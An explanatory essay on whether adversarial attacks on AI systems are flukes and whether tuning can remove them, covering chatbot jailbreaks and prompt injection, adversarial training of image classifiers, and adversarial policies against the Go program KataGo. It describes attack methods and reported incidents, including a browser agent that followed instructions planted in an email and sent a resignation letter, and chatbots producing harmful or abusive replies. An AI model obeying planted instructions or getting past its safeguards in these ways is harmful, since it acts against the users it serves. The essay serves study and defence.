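# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI: are they flukes, and can better tuning remove them?

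## The attacks and the two replies to them

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an attempt to make it fail by choosing its input. The attacker does not break into the developer's computers or rewrite any code. An adversarial input can be a typed message, an edited photograph or a sentence planted on a web page, crafted to make the system do what its designers meant to prevent.

For about ten years, adversarial attacks mainly concerned people who worked on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Zou, Wang and colleagues describe the usual demonstration in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*: someone alters the pixels of a photograph of a pig too slightly for the eye to notice, and the classifier labels it as an unrelated object. Few people outside laboratories could choose the inputs to such systems, so developers did not see the problem as a reason to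 hold a product back. Chatbots, which came later, accept any text from anyone.

People keep finding adversarial inputs for deployed systems, and others have often reproduced the failures. Two common replies are that the failure was a fluke and that better tuning will remove it. Both are reasonable claims about software, and either could be true in a given case, but testing them requires first defining "fluke" and "remove".

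### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to make these predictions from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet and of very mixed quality. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Internet text contains few instructions paired with answers, so the base model does not reliably follow instructions. It also reproduces the bias, abuse and profanity in its training text.

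Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data, of much higher quality. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, outlines a typical sequence. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model on them. People then compare the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Safety tuning is the part of fine-tuning that trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

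Pretraining gives a model general capabilities, including some the developer does not want, and safety fine-tuning then curbs the unwanted ones. NIST points out that attackers can later try to recover them.

### The attacks

A jailbreak is a prompting technique by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. Suppose a publisher sets up a chatbot to discuss a detective novel without ever naming the murderer. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks outright who did it, but it names the murderer when she asks for the speech the detective might give about the case at a retirement dinner. If the same trick worked for nearly every other secret the publisher wanted kept, it would be a universal jailbreak, though studies differ on how wide a range of forbidden requests a technique must cover to count as universal.

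In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them, usually harming the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's own testing program found in Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The program put a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. NIST traces such attacks to a basic feature of language models, which receive instructions and data together as one run of text. Some developers and journalists also use "prompt injection" for tricks that users play themselves, which are jailbreaks in the sense above.

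An attack transfers when someone finds it on one model and it also works on another. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used openly available models, whose inner workings they could inspect, to search for near-nonsense strings that made the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. They then pasted the same strings into ChatGPT, which they could not inspect, and it too stopped refusing many of the requests. They describe the reasons as not fully understood. Newer models have since replaced those of 2023, and by 2025 researchers considered this kind of search unreliable and often preferred other methods. Transfer still matters because it lets an attacker practise on a model that nobody is monitoring.

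Developers can respond to these attacks with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. The publisher might collect a thousand tricks that readers have tried on the detective chatbot, pair each with a polite refusal, and train on the pairs. The difficult question is whether the chatbot then resists a new trick, and the answer depends heavily on how it is tested. A test can use static attacks, which the tester fixed in advance, such as items from a published list. It can also use adaptive attacks, which somebody designs or adjusts against the particular defence in place.

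In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore planted instructions, had let through 2% of the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. In the same setting, a search program that kept revising its attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

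An attack success rate can be either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked goals for which some attempt succeeds. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues report 69% for their search program and 100% for the human participants in a competition that drew more than 500 people. The 100% means that the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, not that one person's next attempt is certain to succeed.

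### Exploits and vulnerabilities

Security specialists distinguish an exploit, a working attack, from the vulnerability, the weakness it uses. One definition of a vulnerability in NIST's glossary of security terms is a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to produce an adverse effect. If a lock opens to any key of roughly the right shape, a burglar's copied key is an exploit, and the flaw in the lock is a vulnerability that remains even if someone confiscates the key.

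*Extracting training data from ChatGPT* describes a prompt, built around repeating a word, that made the chatbot emit passages of its training data. The prompt stopped working after the researchers told OpenAI about it. According to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, the fix dealt with that prompt, but it is "much harder to understand and to patch" the underlying weaknesses, which are that language models memorise training data and that unusual prompts can disrupt their normal behaviour. They warned that other exploits of the same weaknesses might look nothing like theirs.

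### The replies on record

OpenAI gave both replies in a single post. The New York Times had sued the company on 27 December 2023, alleging among other things that its models reproduced Times articles nearly word for word. OpenAI (2024) answered on 8 January that this regurgitation was "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". It said the newspaper had apparently manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts of the articles, and that even such prompts did not typically produce the results shown. OpenAI concluded that the Times had either told the model to regurgitate or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". It added that it was continually making its systems more resistant to such attacks. In a court filing in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024), the company called the outputs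 "highly anomalous" and said the newspaper had paid someone to hack its models.

Microsoft gave a similar explanation that February after its chatbot Copilot told a user who reported having post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, quote a spokesperson who said the behaviour was "limited to a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted" to get past the safety systems. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had posted another disturbing exchange, denied doing anything sneaky. If Fraser is right, his exchange was an ordinary failure that Microsoft wrongly attributed to an attack.

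In May 2024, Google's new AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, advised people to put glue on pizza. Google first spoke of "isolated examples", 9to5Google reported. Google's fuller account, *AI Overviews*, said that many of the screenshots were fake and that the genuine errors generally came from uncommon searches. Practically nobody, it said, had asked how many rocks a person should eat before the answer became a joke. Google reported content-policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. It also said that it makes changes that help with broad sets of queries, including ones it has not yet seen, rather than fixing queries one by one. Most of these errors were not caused by attackers, although Google did notice nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce mistakes. The changes it lists are better detection of nonsense, limits on satire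 and forum posts, and rules about when a summary appears, none of which is tuning.

A company can promise to fix a model through training before it knows what went wrong, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that, thanks to X's millions of users, it could "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". CBS News reported that Musk also said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that this "is being addressed". Within days, according to The Brussels Times' *Elon Musk's AI company apologises for 'Hitler' messages sent by Grok model*, xAI instead blamed new instructions that its programmers had added in an update, including instructions to be frank and not to fear shocking the politically correct.

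OpenAI's December 2025 post on Atlas is much more careful. The company trained a language model to find prompt injections against its browser agent, and it continuously trains new versions of the agent against the attacks this model finds. OpenAI says this "burns in" robustness, but it also says in the post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams.

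By then few large developers were relying on tuning alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails it does less damage. So when an attack stops working on a commercial chatbot, the developer may have retrained the model, used a separate program to block suspicious messages, or closed an account, and only retraining supports the claim about tuning.

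### What "fluke" can mean

A fluke may be something that rarely happens on any given attempt. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one input can produce a failure on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Carlini and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a successful attack. Where the output is random, they suggest, one might count an input X as harmful if

Pr[isToxic(Gen(X))] > ε,

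that is, if the probability that the model's response to X is toxic exceeds some chosen threshold ε. Write p(x), more generally, for the chance that input x makes a system fail on one try. Calling a failure rare per attempt then amounts to saying that p(x) is small even for the inputs attackers use. OpenAI's remark about cherry-picking was a claim of this sort. It predicts that people who run the same prompts again will mostly get nothing, though a small p(x) may be little comfort when an attacker can try thousands of times.

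Google's one in 7 million is a different kind of number. It averages over whatever the public happened to search for. Imagine a system that fails every time on one input in 7 million and never on the rest. Ordinary users will hardly ever see a failure, while an attacker who knows the right input will see one on every try. The average is a fair measure of what a product is like to use, and it reveals almost nothing about how the product stands up to someone who picks x on purpose. (Google's figure also covers only breaches of its content policy, a narrower category than wrong answers.)

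"Fluke" can also mean that a failure is specific to one model or version because of an accident in its training. If a failure is a fluke in this sense, the attack should not work on other developers' models, and it should tend to stop working in the next release even without a targeted fix. Researchers can test this by trying the same technique on several models and their successors.

The word may also mean that the failure has minor consequences. OpenAI argued along these lines when it said that regurgitated articles were no substitute for the newspaper. On this reading, a successful attacker should gain little, such as an embarrassing screenshot or facts available in any library. Whether that holds depends largely on what the system can do. By OpenAI's own account, an agent that reads email and operates a browser could forward private messages, send money or delete files, so a lapse that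 would be minor in a chatbot could do serious harm in an agent.

Reproducing an attack only partly answers the charge that it was a fluke, though people often treat it as a full answer. If twenty strangers try a posted prompt and all get the same failure on the first try, the failure is not rare for that prompt on that version of the model. But it may still be peculiar to that model, and the repetition doesn't show that anyone was harmed. If each of the twenty needed 500 tries, they haven't even ruled out that the failure is rare. How hard an attack was to find is a separate question. According to Nasr and colleagues, the 2023 search method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string, which anyone can then copy in a second.

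### What the tuning claim can mean

The weakest version of the claim is that tuning will stop this exploit, meaning that the published input will fail after the update, though a reworded version may succeed. Developers can often achieve this. The word-repetition prompt stopped working, but whatever method OpenAI used, that is little evidence that other versions of the attack would fail.

A more ambitious developer predicts that tuning will stop the whole class of attack. This prediction covers attacks of the same kind that the developer has never seen, including those that people devise with access to the retrained model. Only adaptive attacks can test this. The developer also needs to define the class beforehand, since otherwise it can assign every surviving attack to some other class.

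Nasr and colleagues' results count heavily against pursuing this aim by training on a fixed collection of known attacks. They do not reject all adversarial training, however, and note that image classifiers have become more robust through training that continually searches for new attacks, at least against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's programme for Atlas resembles this second approach. Its success would support the class-wide claim, whereas a good score on an old list of prompts would not.

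The most demanding version of the claim is that tuning can stop all attacks while keeping the model acceptably useful. Usefulness has to be part of the claim because a chatbot that declines every request is perfectly safe. For example, our publisher could protect the murderer's name by training its chatbot never to discuss books. If the claim is true, no attack will get through and the model will still answer harmless requests. A fair test has to measure both on the same version of the model.

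One working attack is enough to refute the first of those predictions, but no number of failed attacks can establish it, because the testers may have missed an attack that works. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. They set up cases in which they knew an adversarial input existed, and the best automated attacks on text models at the time still failed to find it.

OpenAI rejects the claim that all attacks can be eliminated in the case of prompt injection, but the idea has appeared outside AI labs. During the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, a news report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison listed models that nobody can jailbreak as one possible resolution, while acknowledging that perfect resistance may be impossible.

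## Image classifiers: a decade of adversarial training

Researchers have been trying to train adversarial weaknesses out of image classifiers since 2013, years before there were commercial chatbots to tune. The task is also easier than securing a chatbot, because a classifier chooses from a short list of labels, people seldom dispute which label is right, and the attacker may change a picture only slightly. If better training can remove adversarial weaknesses from any system, it should be able to remove them from image classifiers.

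### Small changes that flip a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs as ostriches.

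Random noise reduced accuracy far less. The classifier still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when the noise made them almost unreadable to people. Much fainter changes, calculated to cause errors, reduced its accuracy to zero.

The same changes also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, though how often varied widely. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a larger one of the same design 6.6% of the time, and digits altered to fool the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise with a greater average size than these changes fooled neither network. Between two simple linear classifiers, the rate reached 87.1%. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described single faint patterns that could be laid over almost any photograph and would usually make a network mislabel it. These patterns worked on other networks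 too. All this is hard to explain as an accident in the training of one network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that when an attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error, the tiny effects add up to a large one because an image has so many pixels. They used this idea to build a fast attack that calculates these directions once and moves every pixel by the same small amount. They then trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked digits. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it remained highly confident in the answers it still got wrong.

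Their explanation assumes that a network behaves almost linearly under small changes to a picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found instead that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The explanation is therefore at best incomplete for deep networks. The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier, though, and it is the easiest way to see what adversarial training does.

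### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a contest between an attacker and a developer:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here x is an image and y its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may add to the image, and the attacker picks the change δ that makes the loss largest. E is the average over D, the population of labelled images the network has to handle. The developer adjusts θ, the network's internal numbers, to minimize this average worst-case loss.

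In most of this research, S contains every change that alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε. For small colour photographs, ε is usually 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A linear classifier can separate pigs (y = +1) from everything else (y = −1) in greyscale pictures of 1,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's difference from mid-grey by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and labels the picture "pig" if s is positive. One such classifier, A, has 1,000 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01. If a photograph of a pig differs from mid-grey by 0.15 at ten pixels and by 0.02 at the other 990, always in the direction that raises the score, its score is 0.01 × (10 × 0.15 + 990 × 0.02) ≈ 0.21.

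The attacker does best by shifting every pixel by 0.031 in the direction that lowers the score. This lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.031 = 0.31, to −0.10, so the classifier no longer labels the image a pig. If the attacker had chosen each pixel's direction at random, the effects would mostly have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.01.

Classifier B uses only the ten strong pixels, with weights of ±0.10, and ignores the rest. A common loss for such classifiers is L = ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which gives these figures for the same photograph:

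| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, original photograph | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Largest drop the attacker can cause | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Score after the attack | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| Loss, original photograph | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Loss after the attack | 0.74 | 0.64 |

If the photograph is typical, a developer who minimises ordinary loss will choose A, and one who solves the min-max problem will choose B. B gains its robustness by discarding the weak but genuine evidence in 990 pixels.

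No such shortcut gives the worst δ for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it in small steps. Each step moved every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then pulled the result back into S if it had left. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test pictures, and it kept arriving at about the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using the same kind of information would do much better. The experiments support this well, but the method's guarantee still depends on the search having come close to the true maximum.

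Their main colour test was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of them correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. They called the robustness significant but "far from satisfactory", and still concluded that secure networks were within reach.

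### Defences that failed

Other researchers proposed defences that seemed to do better, but most of those that outsiders examined closely failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from a single conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the network. Seven relied on disrupting the attacker's calculation of the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Attackers use the gradient to find a harmful δ. A defence can disrupt the calculation, for instance by passing the picture through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient, but the harmful changes still exist. Athalye and colleagues replaced the clean-up step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and devised similar ways round the other obstacles. They broke six of the seven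 defences completely and one partially.

The remaining two defenses were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with the original claim. The other kept only 15%, even though the changes to the images were half as large.

Combining defences had not helped much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on several combinations, which were little stronger than their individual components.

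By 2020 testing had improved, and nearly every new defence came with results against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different strategies, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. They defeated all thirteen, and found that most added no robustness over a baseline model. The successful attacks used known tools and were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried, but each had to be tailored to its target, and no single attack would have beaten every defence. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

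Nasr and colleagues' 2025 retest of language-model defences found the same pattern. A robustness figure from a defence's own inventor is weak evidence, even when the inventor honestly tried to test the defence adaptively. Adversarial training deserves more credit because outsiders have attacked it for years and its figures have barely changed. The broken defences shouldn't count against it, since many of them worked quite differently.

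### Fragile features

Many researchers regarded adversarial inputs as aberrations caused by quirks of high-dimensional spaces or too little training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people can't see.

They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A fragile feature (they say "non-robust") is useful but not robust. The 990 faint pixels in the pig example are fragile, because each differs from mid-grey by only 0.02 and the attacker can shift it by 0.031. Ordinary training rewards any useful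 feature, fragile or not.

Researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new labels look like nonsense, with dogs marked as ships and frogs as trucks. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of normal test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on that version still got 43.7% right. The slight alterations must have carried information that holds for real photographs.

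This would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar pictures will tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that this explanation is incomplete. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten similar ones. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes, the new network scored 2.5% on normal photographs, compared with 23.7% when he used standard changes. So some adversarial inputs contain no useful pattern. Goh (2019),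 in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different doubt, finding that faint traces of ordinary, robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause, and that fixing bugs would leave the fragile features in place. This seems right, and Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks also fit their account of transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit fragile features from Nakkiran's kind, which it calls "adversarial bugs". Such a bug is a fluke in that it belongs to one network, but if a developer retrains the network, an attacker can presumably search it for new ones.

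### What training has bought, and what it cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, because developers may design their defences around the fixed set. These adaptive attacks have lowered some scores. One 2024 entry fell from 75.28% to 73.10% and lost first place.

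The leading CIFAR-10 entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The leaderboard's figures for it and some comparisons follow, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with a hundred classes.

| Collection and network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
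| CIFAR-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, top entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The increase from zero to nearly 74% is a real gain in robustness and the strongest evidence in this field that training on attacks can work against a whole class of them. But it is still far from removing the vulnerability. An attacker who stays within the limit can still defeat the best listed network on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the top CIFAR-100 network fails on more than half.

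The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk. Mądry's network lost about eight points, whereas the 2024 network is about one point below the undefended one in the table (the best undefended classifiers score close to 100%). The main drawback now is the amount of computation needed. Searching for attacks in ten steps makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained their best network on 300 million artificially generated pictures, whereas the original training set has 50,000. Researchers working with smaller networks still have to give up more ordinary accuracy for robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a modest fall in ordinary accuracy as "a common trade-off". One method compared in *Robust Alignment* (2026) scores 52.1% on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures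 and 24.3% under attack.

### Would more computing power finish the job?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the remaining gap was just a matter of scale. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. For picture data of perfect quality it reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is here the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and its training set grow, but E does not. The fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack.

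Even reaching about 90% accuracy on the attacked pictures, which is also what people score, looks impractical. The researchers estimate that it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine powers of ten could be badly wrong, and a more efficient training method would change the estimate, as the researchers stress. Still, the estimate suggests that using more computing power with the present method won't be enough to close the gap.

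The ceiling exists because some attacks change what a picture shows. Three members of the team, along with the language model GPT-4, tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had defeated the best network. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced something that looked like a different one. If a change within the limit turns a horse into something else, "horse" is no longer the right answer, and training shouldn't make the network give it. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. The human figures are rough because they come from three people who knew the project. They also somewhat overstate human performance, because the attacks were aimed at the network and not at human eyes. Still, on these numbers the network trails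 people by about 17 points that invalid pictures can't explain.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. But its attacks were random changes, masks and image corruptions, so the result is little evidence of how models would hold up against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

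*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studied the same question in text, using language models of several sizes trained as spam classifiers. It measured the compute adversarial training needed to bring attack success below 10% against a 128-step version of the search that Zou and colleagues had used on chatbots. That compute grew at roughly the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grew in direct proportion to size, so the defence took up a shrinking share of the total. This result is more hopeful than the one for images, but the target was much less demanding, since it covered only one kind of attack on a two-way classification and allowed a success rate of up to 10%.

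### Changes that training did not cover

The min-max formula protects only against changes that belong to S, a set the developer chooses. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and also tested it against larger changes. It held up at or below the limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon above it. Some limit is unavoidable, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the picture a uniform grey.

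Changing the type of limit instead of its size gave mixed results. The digit network kept much of its accuracy when the limit applied to the overall size of the change and individual pixels could move further. But Athalye and colleagues cited other work for the view that, in general, training only on changes capped per pixel gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

Robustness can fail to carry over even within S if the attacks used in training are too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on Goodfellow's one-step attack at the larger limits, the networks resisted that attack but showed no robustness to the multi-step search, which used the same set of permitted changes. Similarly, nine years later, none of the spam classifiers, whatever their size, reached the 10% target after training on a weaker attack that substituted random tokens.

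## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that retraining did not secure

Image classifiers make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, so their adversarial weaknesses might disappear if they became good enough at their task. The board game Go lets us test that idea, because the best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. KataGo, created by David Wu and first published in 2019, is the strongest one that anyone can download and study.

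*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives two other reasons why Go should be easier to secure than pictures or text. An attacker can only make legal moves, which leaves few options on each turn. And because one player's gain is always the other's loss, a program that gets better at resisting hostile opponents also gets better at Go, without the loss of ordinary accuracy that an image classifier can suffer.

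### How KataGo learns and plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. When both players pass, the game ends and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position, gives each possible next move a probability, and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches by trying the more promising moves and following the likely replies. It uses the network to judge the resulting positions and devotes more of the search to lines that turn out well. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the "visit count" measures how many moves the search evaluates and that a higher count makes the program stronger. Tseng and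 colleagues put the superhuman threshold for a late-2023 KataGo network at just 64 visits per move.

The network learns from a huge number of games that KataGo plays against itself. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and which side won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better games to learn from. Idealised versions of self-play provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which gave researchers some reason to hope that KataGo's training had already made it robust.

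### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. To search ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

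An untrained adversary would lose every game against a superhuman opponent and learn little, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first exploit was almost a technicality, because it depended on the scoring rules KataGo was set up to use. Under those rules, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones scattered through KataGo's territory and kept a small corner for itself. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. Trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, the adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search.

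Wang and colleagues fixed this by hand-coding a rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program, which was about as strong as the original. The reply that developers can fix such failures was therefore right in this case, although the fix involved no retraining. Such a rule was possible because the exploit depended on a single, easily identified move.

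The researchers then repeated the procedure against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. In this "cyclic" attack, the adversary builds a small group of stones, induces KataGo to surround it with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to rescue the ring. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only when the position is lost, often one move before the capture.

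The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. These games used the original program, without the passing rule, so the patch had not caused the new weakness. The failure is not a fluke in the sense of rarely happening on a given attempt.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, which is a lot for a hobbyist. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but apparently nobody had exploited the weakness before.

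More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not secure it. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of another 50 when it used ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for most purposes.

### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are high for a player that loses to amateurs, which should win practically no games against either program. A person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank roughly among the best 250 players. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was facing.

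The attack transferred much more successfully when people played it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine.

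In normal play, however, people can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional therefore received two extra stones and more time.

Other players have since used cyclic attacks against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, so the weakness isn't an accident of one program's training. An individual attack can still work better on some networks than on others. The adversary that beat the latest KataGo network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly against a much earlier one.

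### Retraining on hand-made positions

In December 2022, after the researchers had published an early version of their work, KataGo's training run began to include the cyclic attack. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way, and this share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions online. The aim was to teach KataGo about rings without weakening its normal play.

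Retraining worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network searching only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by attacking rings but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Wang's, continued this work. Their standard for a robust program allowed imperfect play, but the program had to never make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, take a great deal of computation to attack, and be able to use extra search to overcome its weaknesses. The cyclic attack was a class of attack defined in advance, which people could recognise and easily teach beginners to resist, so it seemed a good candidate for a whole class of attack that retraining might stop.

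Their targets were KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this special training as the May 2023 network. One new adversary won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training the network. It relied on the rule against repeating an earlier board position, which prevents endless loops, rather than on rings. KataGo would needlessly give up two stones when this rule blocked it from capturing one back, and the adversary would use the opening to revive a group that had seemed dead.

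This "gift" attack is odd because KataGo had trained with the repetition rule, and its network receives a marker for moves that the rule forbids. David Wu looked at the network's raw predictions and found that they were the same whichever version of the rule was in force. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless and the rule almost never affects which move is best. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than mistakes about rings, and the attack becomes much less effective at high visit counts.

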